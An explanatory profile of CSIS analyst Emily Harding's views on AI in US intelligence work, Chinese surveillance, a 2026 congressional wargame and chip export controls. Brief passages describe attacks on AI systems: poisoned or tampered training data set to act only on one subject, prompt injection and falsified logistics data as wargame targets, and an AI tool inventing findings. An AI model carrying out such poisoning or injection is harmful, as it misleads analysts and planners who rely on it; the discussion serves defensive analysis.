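# Emily Harding on AI, US–China Rivalry and the Intelligence Race

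## Who Emily Harding is and why she thinks technology will decide the US–China rivalry

Emily Harding is a former CIA analyst who studies how new technology changes intelligence work and war. She directs the Intelligence, National Security, and Technology Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. She argues that technology will do much to decide the rivalry between the United States and China. In her view, the country that leads in technology and puts it to use gains influence over other states, deters its rival and fights from a better position if deterrence fails. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a large part of that argument, but it was not among the three technologies she most wanted the US government to push when she made the argument in 2023.

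### Her career and the institutions around her

Harding had worked in national security for nearly 20 years when CSIS hired her (CSIS, 2021). She began as a CIA analyst, then managed analysts, and led the agency's Iraq Group while the Islamic State was trying to take over Iraq and Syria. She was also director for Iran at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Later, as deputy staff director of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the spy agencies, she led its investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Her current CSIS biography, *Emily Harding*, lists the same posts and adds a second CSIS title, vice president of the Defense and Security Department. An undated page from the consultancy WestExec, also titled *Emily Harding*, names her as a principal there, but it gives an old CSIS title, so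 she may no longer hold the role.

These posts gave Harding first-hand knowledge of how intelligence agencies behave. When CSIS (2023) launched the program she directs, it called her a "producer, consumer, and overseer of intelligence". Her views on whether an agency can absorb a new tool rest on that experience. None of the posts was in engineering or focused on China, and she relies on interviews and other people's research for her views on what a given technology will be able to do.

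These agencies make up the US intelligence community (IC). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, lists 18 agencies and organisations in *What We Do* and says their task is to gather and analyse the intelligence needed for foreign policy and national security. The CIA reports on foreign threats using every kind of source, and the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts electronic signals and handles codes. The agencies' customers, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community, include the president, other policymakers, law enforcement and the military.

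Export controls, by contrast, are rules that ban the sale of listed goods abroad or require a license for it. The United States has kept them in peacetime since the 1940s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023). The most important goods in the AI rivalry are advanced chips, which supply the processing power ("compute") that developers need to train and run AI models. Washington has been tightening its controls on China since 2018, though in December 2025 President Trump said he would let the chip designer Nvidia sell its second-best AI chip to China.

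CSIS dates from 1962 and describes itself as bipartisan and nonprofit. CSIS's *Financial Information* lists individuals, foundations, corporations and government agencies as its funders. CSIS takes no institutional policy positions, as Harding reminded Congress at the start of her January 2026 testimony, *Defense through Offense* (Harding, 2026). Her arguments are therefore her own and her co-authors', and her CSIS colleagues may take different positions on China or chips.

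### What a technological lead is supposed to bring

Harding makes her general case most fully in *Seven Critical Technologies for Winning the Next War*, an April 2023 report written with Harshana Ghoorhoo, then a research assistant at CSIS. It starts from the premise that China and other adversaries want to remake the global order, and that a race for technology underlies the contests over wealth, allies, intelligence and military strength. Harding and Ghoorhoo (2023) write that whoever shows a technological advantage gains "an edge in global influence" and an advantage at every level of conflict, and that the technological advantage is itself a deterrent.

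They sort future conflict into two forms, a "slow smolder" and a "hot blast", and illustrate both with Taiwan. In the smolder, Beijing undermines Taiwan's democratic institutions, supports politicians who favour unification and persuades Taipei that the Americans would stay out of a fight. Taiwan eventually gives in to economic threats or promises, without Beijing firing a shot. In the blast, Beijing tries to win outright before the United States or Australia can arrive. It launches massed precision strikes, takes control of communications and tries to kill or capture Taiwan's leaders.

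Technology serves different purposes in a smolder and a blast. In a smolder, the United States needs to notice small signs early, which means sorting enormous quantities of data. It also needs to look like the winning side, and the paper predicts that governments will announce scientific breakthroughs partly to impress allies and unsettle rivals. In a blast, the United States needs forces that can scatter across the Pacific, communicate while the enemy attacks their satellites and cables, and go without resupply for unknown periods.

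The authors say China's technology already makes American spying harder. Chinese authorities have covered cities with cameras and kept years of footage, and with facial recognition they can trace the past movements of anyone they suspect of meeting an American officer. Intelligence professionals call this ubiquitous technical surveillance, meaning the cameras, phone records, biometric checks and online traces that make it hard for anyone to move unobserved. The authors conclude that recruiting human sources will become so risky that it will be worth attempting only for exceptionally valuable intelligence, such as insight into what leaders are deciding.

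Harding and Ghoorhoo's account of what each side would need in a fight over Taiwan is detailed and plausible. They start from the larger premise that a technological lead turns into influence and deterrence, but they do not compare past rivalries to see how often the technological leader prevailed. They acknowledge the limits of forecasting, citing former defence secretary Robert Gates's remark that America has never correctly predicted its next war.

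They do answer two objections to moving with wartime urgency. The first is that American industry expanded to meet the need in the Second World War and would do so again. They reply that the build-up began years before the United States entered that war, and that supply chains are now far more global. The second is that rushing towards a war footing would provoke the war it was meant to prevent. They reply that deterrence is impossible without a credible ability to respond. That is true, but it answers only half of the objection, because they do not explain how Beijing could tell a deterrent from preparations for an attack. Harding seems to have noticed this gap. Closing the launch event, transcribed in CSIS's *Report Launch*, she said that the paper tried to create urgency while keeping the peace, and admitted that the panel had not discussed the peace.

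It is also unclear what it means to "lead" in technology. The 2023 paper already called a technology that "sits on a shelf" irrelevant. At the launch, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, went further, saying that the side that can take in, test and field new tools fastest will have the advantage, whatever the tools are. By September 2025 Harding had moved close to Moore's position. *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, a CSIS chapter she wrote with Aosheng Pusztaszeri, argues that having the best technology is no longer decisive by itself, and that speed in integrating, adapting and countering it also matters. The chapter includes a case that challenges the idea that technology decides wars, since Israel's border defences around Gaza were full of technology but failed on 7 October 2023.

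### Seven technologies, and why AI is not a "sprint"

Harding and her colleagues interviewed people in government, industry and venture capital and found broad agreement on 30 or more technologies that the United States should advance, but disagreement over how to shorten the list. They narrowed it to seven by asking how much difference each technology would make to national security within ten years, how much it needed government support to reach the market, and whether the government could absorb it.

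| Technology | Track | Some expected uses |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, redundant communications | Sprint | Networks that reroute signals when an enemy knocks out a node |
| Quantum technology | Sprint | Breaking current encryption; navigating without GPS |
| Bioengineering | Sprint | New materials, fuels and medicines; defence against engineered pathogens |
| Space-based sensors | Follow | Satellites that pick out important images in orbit |
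| High-performance batteries | Follow | Power for drones, hidden devices and troops far from supply lines |
| Robotics | Follow | Clearing mines, carrying loads, recovering the wounded |
| AI and machine learning | Follow | Sorting data, warning of attack, cyber offence and defence, support for commanders |

The government should devote money and senior officials' attention to a "sprint" technology as if the country were already at war. A technology qualifies if it meets at least one of three conditions: the need is urgent, research takes a long time, or the first country to succeed will gain a large advantage and the United States is in danger of falling behind. Quantum computing is the clearest example of the last condition, since a country that could secretly break its rival's encryption could read the rival's messages, including old ones, for as long as the secret held. Bioengineering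 is on the list because medical companies drive the field and have little reason to develop, say, self-healing textiles for soldiers. The paper makes a more mundane case for communications, citing a US Army study of tent-based command posts that take hours to set up and need thousands of feet of copper wire.

For a "follow" technology, the government should encourage what companies are already building, buy it and adapt it. AI is in this category because private investment was already strong and many companies were targeting both civilian and military customers. Harding and Ghoorhoo rank the four follow technologies by how much government involvement each needs, and AI comes third, ahead of only robotics.

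It would be a mistake to read this as a low opinion of AI. The authors state that the seven are "not in order of importance", and the rest of the report bears them out. They divide the uses of the technologies into foundational, strategic and tactical, and AI is the only one with a place in all three. When they match technologies to seven capabilities that the country will need, AI appears by name under five, more than any other. They also gave their experts an imaginary billion dollars to spend on a single project, and AI, especially for autonomous systems, received the most votes. (Uniformed officers preferred communications. A proposal to rebuild government purchasing from the ground up got laughs and knowing nods.)

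In 2023, Harding and Ghoorhoo saw AI as the most widely useful of seven technologies and trusted the market to produce it, so the claim that Harding sees AI as *the* decisive arena goes beyond what she wrote then. Their urgency about AI concerned access and adoption, such as how companies could train systems on government data without endangering secrets. At the launch she called AI "a hot topic right now" and moved on to robotics. Later in the discussion she wondered whether AI might slow some decisions, since policymakers always want more information and a machine that never stops producing answers would give them a reason to wait.

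Two things weaken the ranking as evidence. First, about half of the fifteen experts named in the report worked for arms makers, technology companies or venture-capital firms, which gave them a commercial interest in what Washington decides to buy. Second, the judgement on AI is dated. One interviewee thought AI was ready for data analysis but not for the field, because it could not reason well enough, and the report based a recommendation for new research on that remark. By March 2026 the intelligence agencies were reporting that AI had influenced targeting in recent wars.

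The "follow" strategy could also make a government dependent on private companies. The paper describes this danger in the case of satellites, where Ukraine came to rely on a private company for critical communications and found its security subject to the whims of that company's leaders. A government that lets industry lead on AI runs the same risk, but the paper's recommendations on AI do not address it.

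### AI comes first in 2024

Ten months later, in February 2024, Harding's order had changed. In *2024 Priorities for the Intelligence Community*, she told the House intelligence committee that five technologies were especially important for intelligence work: AI, quantum technology, space-based technologies, batteries and bioengineering. She set robotics and secure communications aside as "defense-centric". She gave AI by far the most space and urged agencies to accept more risk in testing it.

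This partly ranks AI higher than before, but it also reflects a change of audience, from the whole defence establishment to the overseers of the intelligence agencies. Those agencies mainly sort information, which is what she says AI does best. She said she dwelt on AI because of "the focus on that area over the last two years", a reason based on the attention AI had received rather than its rank among technologies. Her opening account of what AI can do comes almost word for word from the 2023 report, and most of what follows describes AI work already under way at the NSA, the CIA and other agencies. She made her most dramatic claims about other technologies, saying that quantum computing will make the impossible possible and might make the encryption on top-secret networks obsolete within five years, and that bioengineering "is the future". She still called for a sprint on quantum technology,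 but did not call for one on AI.

### The official view in 2026

The agencies now publicly give AI more prominence than her 2023 list did. The Annual Threat Assessment (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), published in March, starts from nearly the same premise as Harding, that leadership in emerging technologies increasingly defines global power and influence. But its technology chapter covers only AI and quantum computing. The agencies call AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor, one that "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". They judge that the United States still leads, including in chip design, and add that humans must keep control of the machines.

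The 2030 date is China's ambition, and the agencies do not estimate how likely China is to achieve it. A Reuters story carried by Nukta had already reported the same aim from the 2025 assessment. The agencies differ from Harding more significantly in their reasoning. They say that leadership in AI gives the United States a first-mover advantage, and that other powers' progress is challenging it. In 2023, one of the conditions that qualified a technology for a sprint was a large first-mover advantage at risk. Harding and Ghoorhoo applied that condition to quantum technology and left AI to industry. By the agencies' description, AI would now be a strong candidate for the sprint list.

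According to the assessment, China is also driving AI adoption at scale, at home and abroad, through its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. Harding and Ghoorhoo had already written that American progress in getting critical technologies into use had been "halting at best".

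## Her case that US intelligence agencies could fall behind China

Harding thinks US agencies are too slow to adopt the tools that could make up for the damage surveillance is doing to their human spying. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, her chapter in a CSIS collection on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, extends her 2023 warning about that surveillance. Just after the Cold War, she writes, information was scarce and agencies risked lives to get it. Now the world produces more than 400 million terabytes of data a day, and the costly part is processing and making sense of it. Rival services can use the same data to find American officers.

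### One photograph and ten years of footage

In her main example, a foreign intelligence service has a picture of a suspected case officer, someone who recruits and runs secret sources, meeting a possible source. The service uses facial recognition to find the officer in stored footage from the past ten years. It then identifies the people who appear alongside the officer, any of whom could be a source. One careless meeting can therefore expose an entire operation, including people the officer met years earlier.

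Harding contrasts this with a case from 2010, when a team from Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, killed a senior Hamas member in Dubai. Emirati investigators identified the team within a month from surveillance footage and travel and phone records. They started with a killing, a city and a date. In Harding's example, the service starts with only a suspicion, and it can search data from years when nobody had reason to watch the officer.

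Travelling under a false name has become harder too. Biometric passports link a name to physical traits, and an invented person has no social media history going back decades. A border guard can ask a traveller about the route to their childhood school and check the answer on Google Maps.

The ten-year search can cover only the footage that the service can get. Harding writes that a service can follow an officer "across the world", and she notes that Chinese companies sell security systems globally. But a company that sells a camera does not necessarily have access to its footage, and she cites no case of Chinese intelligence searching another country's archive. China has reportedly identified CIA officers abroad by other means. In 2020, Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* described surveillance so open that US officials wondered whether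 the Chinese wanted them to notice it.

### The Chinese system for tracking spies

Harding also states as fact that the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, has developed an AI system that can track American spies and other foreign agents. The claim appears to come from a December 2023 New York Times investigation, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Chinese spy agency rising to challenge CIA*. The reporters wrote that they were the first to disclose the ministry's interest in such a system.

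The Times reporters have good evidence that the MSS asked for the surveillance system. They obtained internal memos of meetings at which Chinese intelligence officers complained to contractors about the cameras in Beijing's embassy district. The officers wanted a program that would produce instant dossiers on every person of interest there and analyse their behaviour, using licence plates, phone data, contacts and scores of cameras. The evidence that the MSS got the system is weaker because it comes from unnamed US officials and one unnamed person who knew about the deal, and the Times agreed not to name the contractors. None of these sources provided a public test of how well the system works. The memos also concern only one district of one city, which Harding's sentence doesn't mention.

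The same investigation contains evidence against her conclusion that traditional collection has become "nearly impossible" without extraordinary precautions. In August 2023 the MSS announced that it had caught two Chinese citizens spying for the CIA, one recruited in Japan and the other in Italy. People briefed on US intelligence told the Times that at least some of the detained Chinese citizens had worked for the United States, and that they knew of no evidence the MSS had broken the wider network. So the CIA was apparently still recruiting Chinese sources, at least outside China.

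### OSCAR and the 364 hours

Harding wants the agencies to make up for some of what they lose in secret collection with open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is drawn from public or commercially available information. In *Move Over JARVIS, Meet OSCAR* (January 2022), she imagined an AI assistant that would handle the volume of material by sorting millions of images and pages and pointing an analyst to the few that matter. OSCAR stands for open-source, cloud-based, AI-enabled reporting, and JARVIS is the digital butler in the Iron Man films.

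She explained the appeal of OSCAR on a podcast from the defence-intelligence company Janes. As a manager at the CIA, she sometimes had to ask an analyst to write an item for the President's Daily Brief within two or three hours, and the analyst would go pale at the amount of reading. She thought about 80 percent of the technology for OSCAR was already available. One company's software could condense two weeks of reporting into a 20-page summary for someone new to a subject.

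Harding surveyed a group of experts on the main obstacle to the agencies adopting new tools, and most chose the last option on her list, an "amorphous culture problem". She called including that option a mistake because it told her little, but the result led her to a more specific explanation. She says analysts are too busy answering today's questions to try new tools, so they do not demand them. Security officers are not promoted for taking risks. Buying software is also slow, and 18 months counts as quick for FedRAMP, the government's approval process for cloud services.

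Agencies also insist on copying public data onto classified networks. Defense One's *New Report Offers Glimpse Of How AI Will Remake Spywork* quotes the brief's criticism of "recreating the internet in a classified environment" at great expense. Harding would instead leave the data on commercial cloud servers and analyse it there.

She gives much less evidence for her comparison with China. In an opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, she wrote that China had "shifted decisively" towards collecting data, training data scientists and building AI, while the US government was only talking about the problem. She offered no figures for either side. The Times investigation includes one example in her favour. In 2022 a Canadian company, TechInsights, revealed that China's leading chipmaker had produced a 7-nanometre chip. An adviser to the RAND Corporation said the advance had surprised Washington,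 though a US official replied that the agencies already believed the company capable of it. Another senior official told the Times that analysts were overlooking valuable unclassified sources in China.

The OSCAR brief says such a tool could save an analyst as much as 364 hours a year "by some estimates". That is about 17 percent of a 2,080-hour working year. The number almost certainly comes from the consultancy Deloitte, which published the same maximum and, like Harding, converted it into "more than 45 working days".

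Deloitte's 364-hour estimate comes from a model, not from timing analysts at work. The consultants started with a US Labor Department database of the tasks in each occupation. Very few intelligence analysts had answered the survey behind it, so the consultants added tasks from similar jobs, such as police investigator. They gave each task a rough level of effort and used an algorithm to score how easily a machine could do it, with lower scores for work that needs social skill, creativity or dexterity. They built the model around 2019, before language models could draft a usable report, so the estimate could just as easily be too low as too high for current tools.

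They also warned that AI could take up more of analysts' time. Electronic health records were meant to reduce doctors' work, but doctors ended up spending longer documenting visits. At one federal agency, investigators rarely followed up the leads an AI pilot produced because they preferred their own.

CSIS discloses that Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing to the intelligence agencies, funded the OSCAR brief. One contributor, Sean Roche, had left a long intelligence career to work for the company. On the podcast, Harding repeated Roche's analogy that people will board a Boeing 737 flown by a stranger because they trust the aircraft and the training, and that agencies should come to trust the cloud in the same way. The case for commercial cloud needs backing from someone with nothing to sell, and Deloitte also works for federal security agencies, so it does not provide that.

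### Her remedies

In a February 2024 statement to the House intelligence committee, Harding turned her diagnosis into questions that Congress could ask the agencies. She said the agencies send officers into danger every day but are cautious when they buy software or analyse information. She wanted them to raise their risk tolerance, accepting a greater chance of harm in order to act or adopt tools sooner.

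Harding would have agencies first try AI tools on unclassified systems, which intelligence officers call the "low side". OSINT suits this because the material is not secret. Only tools that proved useful would go through the slower vetting needed for classified systems, the "high side". She would also have new recruits work on OSINT while they wait months for security clearances, so that they learn data skills and earn a salary instead of taking another job.

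Companies need government data to train and test their products, and she proposed two tiers of access. Researchers in general would get a cleaned, probably public data set. Vetted companies would work with more sensitive data in a "sandbox", a closed environment where they could demonstrate what their systems do. American companies would get in by default, and a security officer who wanted to keep one out would have to show why.

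Harding asked agencies to consider buying products that already meet 80 percent of their needs. Software for officers with physical impairments exists commercially and needs few changes, but a payroll system that tracks officers' cover identities and pays them in a way that fits their cover has to be built specially. Agencies write long lists of required features for both kinds of product, so a company with a good existing tool may have to spend millions reworking it before it knows whether it has won the contract.

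Harding's last main remedy is to let analysts appeal when a security officer refuses to approve a tool. The officer takes little personal risk by refusing, while the analysts have to work without the tool. The appeal would go to someone senior enough to accept the risk, probably the agency's deputy director. Explicit approval from that level would also protect junior staff from blame if something went wrong.

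This is a sensible answer to the incentives she describes, but because agencies share data and networks, a deputy director at one agency may accept a risk that other agencies will bear. Harding asks leaders to be explicit about the risks they take, but she does not suggest how much risk is too much, and her statement includes no example of a tool that an agency was right to refuse.

### Poisoned data, invented findings and intruders

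Harding conceded to the committee that the agencies cannot let poisoned data or biased algorithms distort their work, but she judged extreme caution "likely more dangerous" than some risk in testing. In her chapter on transparency, she writes that intelligence services have too little classified data to train AI systems, so many will create artificial data. Artificial data magnifies errors and loses the natural variation of real events, and a rival who tampered with a widely used set could damage many systems at once. Testing a tool for a few months on a lower-classification network might not reveal tampering designed to take effect only on a particular subject.

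She also calls an AI system that invents preparations for a coup "exceedingly dangerous", and wants tools that show their sources. An analyst who checked those sources would catch a fabricated coup, but would be less likely to catch a plausible misreading of genuine sources. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI assessments sound authoritative and that the models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may then pass on to one another.

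Harding's own account of the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 gives reason to be cautious about the benefits of sorting intelligence faster. Israel had a copy of the attack plan at least a year beforehand. An analyst noticed that a Hamas exercise matched it, a review team issued four warnings, and dozens of Israeli SIM cards were activated the night before. Israeli officials misread this information because they had already decided what Hamas intended. Deloitte's consultants cite older research in which extra data made analysts more confident without making them more accurate. An AI assistant could challenge a fixed belief or supply more material to support it, and counting the hours OSCAR saved would not show which had happened.

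A suspected case of foreign penetration came in November 2026, when the CIA and at least two other agencies discovered a breach of an unclassified open-source intelligence system, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Investigators suspect China but have not confirmed it, and the attackers may have used an AI hacking tool called Artex. Officials said classified material was not at risk. Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes a source who said no other systems were in danger.

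The breach partly supports Harding's advice, since she proposed starting on the low side so that a failure would not expose secrets. It also makes the low side look less safe than she suggested. On the Janes podcast, she raised the concern that an adversary could infer the agencies' priorities from analysts' searches, but said that many of those priorities are obvious and that agencies can disguise their searches. But an intruder who can alter the data could also mislead an AI tool that draws on it.

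### What the agencies have adopted since

Much of Harding's diagnosis dates from 2022 and 2024, and the agencies have made considerable progress in adopting AI since then. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no person took part in writing it. Ellis expected all of the CIA's analytic platforms to have AI "coworkers" within two years. They would help draft key judgments, edit text and check drafts against the agency's standards, much like OSCAR but within the CIA's own systems. He said officers would manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

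The CIA's leadership now also talks about risk much as Harding does. Director John Ratcliffe said the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach because it "doesn't exist" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026). He has reorganised the offices that buy and run technology, partly to speed up commercial purchases (SC Media, *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing*, 2026). The CIA also plans to use a $1 billion Amazon incentive programme for moving intelligence agencies to the cloud. The NSA seems to be at an earlier stage with some of its analysts' work. In September, DiMolfetta quoted its cybersecurity chief as saying that tasks taking days or weeks *will* be done "much faster" (*NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026).

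So the government is now doing more than talking. It is unclear whether analysts have changed how they work, because a count of projects does not measure how many people use the results. Harding warned Congress in 2024 against starting "a thousand pilot programs" instead of pursuing a few priorities.

The agencies have also run into an obstacle that she did not emphasise, and that a deputy director has no authority to remove by overruling cautious security officers. Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled its products a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out, which the company challenged in court. Ellis did not name Anthropic, but said that the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use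 of AI and would buy from several.

### The July 2026 wargame

Harding's recent work also covers China's use of AI. On 21 July 2026, CSIS ran a wargame on AI-enabled cyberattacks against American infrastructure for members of two House committees. CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026) lists Harding and Benjamin Jensen, who directs the CSIS Futures Lab, as the contacts for the event, and says it was funded by general support for CSIS. Harding and Jensen also wrote CSIS's *Red Kraken*, which describes the exercise and its lessons. It credits CSIS as a whole with leading the exercise and does not say who designed it. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026) does not mention Harding, so calling it her wargame would overstate what these sources show.

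The game opened in summer 2027 with a huge Chinese military exercise that effectively quarantined Taiwan. The lawmakers played Washington, and an AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets. Five were conventional, such as ports and freight rail, and five involved AI or data, such as logistics software and prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in what an AI system reads). A side won a target by placing three more tokens on it than its opponent.

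Red Kraken first attacked West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. It then also attacked the software and IT services that connect shippers with the military. In the last move, it targeted the data that AI systems use to schedule cargo, so that American planners would work from false information. Jensen and Harding conclude that Beijing could gain from delay and confusion, without doing lasting damage, while Washington was still deciding what to do.

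The rules made a result like this likely because the lawmakers placed their defences first and Red Kraken then responded to them. If each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target, the attacker could put six on each of five targets and win all five without knowing anything about Chinese doctrine. Jensen and Harding say the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but they had no real Chinese decisions in such a crisis to compare it with. The 2027 date was also a device for the game. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) notes that US agencies judged earlier in the year that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027.

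The exercise tested the defence of ports and software, not whether American spies are adopting AI more slowly than Chinese ones. But Jensen and Harding urge the intelligence community to learn more about the Chinese side. They want it to keep detailed lists of signs that rivals are adopting AI, and to have experts on staff or "a phone call away" to explain them.

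## Her views on chip exports, and the dispute over DeepSeek

Harding has said much less about chip exports than about how intelligence agencies adopt technology. Her main comments on exports come from a Bloomberg interview on 25 November 2026, which EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* summarises. She gave the interview during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that may have helped China obtain restricted Nvidia chips. She wanted policymakers to look harder at exports but proposed no particular rule. In the wider debate over chip controls, both supporters and critics often cite the January 2025 success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, as evidence for their side.

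### How chip controls work, and how they leak

AI developers can improve their models with more compute, better algorithms or better data. Compute is the easiest of these for a government to restrict because it depends on physical chips, and Nvidia has had about 90 percent of the AI chip market. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the aim of export controls as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own.

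The first big package of controls, in October 2022, failed because officials misunderstood how Nvidia makes chips. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI strategy at the Pentagon before he joined CSIS, explains the mistake in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (March 2025). The rule restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips exchange data when many work together. Officials assumed Nvidia would need years to design a powerful chip that stayed under one of the limits.

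But Nvidia builds redundancy and electrical fuses into its chips to work around manufacturing defects. It blew fuses on its A100 chip to slow the interconnect, left the processing power alone, and sold the result to China as the A800. The H800, a slowed version of the newer H100, needed only minor re-engineering. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not block the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, although that includes chips rarely used for AI.

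Once the government had closed that gap, smuggling became worthwhile. Allen cites industry sources who say large operations were moving H100s into China by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Yang (2026) reported in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that Nvidia chips had reached Chinese universities under US restrictions.

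TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia* explains that a Chinese company barred from buying an advanced processor could still rent time on one abroad. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering in April 2026, would make companies verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. That could expose smuggling, but a rented chip in Singapore or Malaysia may already be in its authorised place. Washington has therefore written a separate rule on rented access, and EconoTimes reports that tighter rules on access to AI chips took effect on 19 November.

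China can also make its own chips. In February 2025 Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told President Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70 percent self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Allen expected Huawei and its manufacturer, SMIC, to stay a generation or more behind for years because export controls also keep them from buying the machines that print the finest circuits.

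Two recent estimates suggest that the leaks are large. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a common rule of thumb for an H100 and its share of the server, that would be roughly a million chips, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power. The estimates measure different things, since Grunewald includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Neither is precise, because the people involved in this trade work hard to hide it.

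### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. By mid-2022, before the first controls, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 A100s, a number that only four other Chinese companies could match. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released a model called R1, which Allen considered broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in a day.

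Much of the shock came from a report that DeepSeek had trained a model for about $5.6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's paper on V3, an earlier model than R1. The company had used 2,788,000 hours of processing on H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour. The figure excluded the cost of buying the chips, serving the model to users, and running the hundreds of experiments that taught DeepSeek's researchers how to do the final run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had spent $1.63 billion on servers.

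Allen points out that DeepSeek's paper was clear about what the number covered, so the company did not mislead anyone on this point. It is less certain which chips DeepSeek used. Several of its techniques suit chips with slow interconnects, which is good evidence that it trained on H800s. But SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, thought it also had at least 10,000 H100s. No one could legally sell those to China, so DeepSeek would have had an obvious reason to keep quiet about them.

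Harding does not seem to have commented publicly on DeepSeek, though she may have done so in one of the 117 news items that CSIS lists as featuring her. Other people wrote CSIS's best-known analyses of the episode. Allen covered chips, and Matt Pearl, Julia Brock and Anoosh Kumar covered security in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*.

Pearl, Brock and Kumar want President Trump to ban DeepSeek under the law Congress passed to deal with TikTok. They note that the company stores users' data in China, where it must by law cooperate with the intelligence services, and that its R1 model blocked none of the harmful prompts in Cisco's tests. A ban would do much more to protect the data than to prevent misuse. R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Companies can therefore run it on their own servers without sending data to China,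 and criminals who have already downloaded it can ignore an American ban.

### Did the controls fail or were they late?

Critics think DeepSeek showed that the controls were backfiring. Angela Zhang, a law professor whom Allen quotes, argued that by limiting access to chips Washington had "inadvertently spurred" Chinese innovation. The Cipher Brief published a similar argument, that the controls gained time but also produced a Chinese technology industry free of Western influence. In a debate reported by IT Brief UK, the technology analyst Paul Triolo said that the controls had pushed Chinese companies to work together and become more competitive. A Chatham House article makes the broader argument that controls focus too much on hardware and that this approach no longer suits AI.

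Allen accepts that the H800's limits influenced which efficiencies DeepSeek looked for, but denies that the controls caused the search. American labs were looking for efficiencies too, and the research group Epoch AI had estimated that better algorithms were already improving AI's performance about threefold a year. DeepSeek's results were in line with that trend. He also asks how far ahead DeepSeek would have been with unrestricted chips, and argues that the controls' worst effects on China were still to come, as American companies built much larger clusters of newer chips.

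Allen's best evidence comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, who said in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Liang also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. A chief executive who wants more chips has a reason to complain about restrictions, but Liang said this six months before DeepSeek became famous. Allen also cites DeepSeek's outages in early 2025, but this evidence is weaker. He thinks the company ran short of computing power, while DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, and he offers no direct evidence against that explanation.

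Allen's reading of the episode is more convincing. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly or entirely on chips that Washington had failed to restrict in time, so its success is weak evidence of what a tighter rule would have done. But his defence of the policy depends on governments preventing large-scale smuggling and keeping Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia. He called both "exceedingly difficult" and said that controls could only slow China down. If the 2026 estimates are even roughly right, governments have not prevented large-scale smuggling. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, by other authors, supports denying China the best chips but warns that restrictions alone are not enough.

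### The Megaspeed case

In three years, Megaspeed went from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips, according to a CNN investigation summarised in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). It bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, Grunewald writes. The rules long allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad that they could not buy, but American officials also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China.

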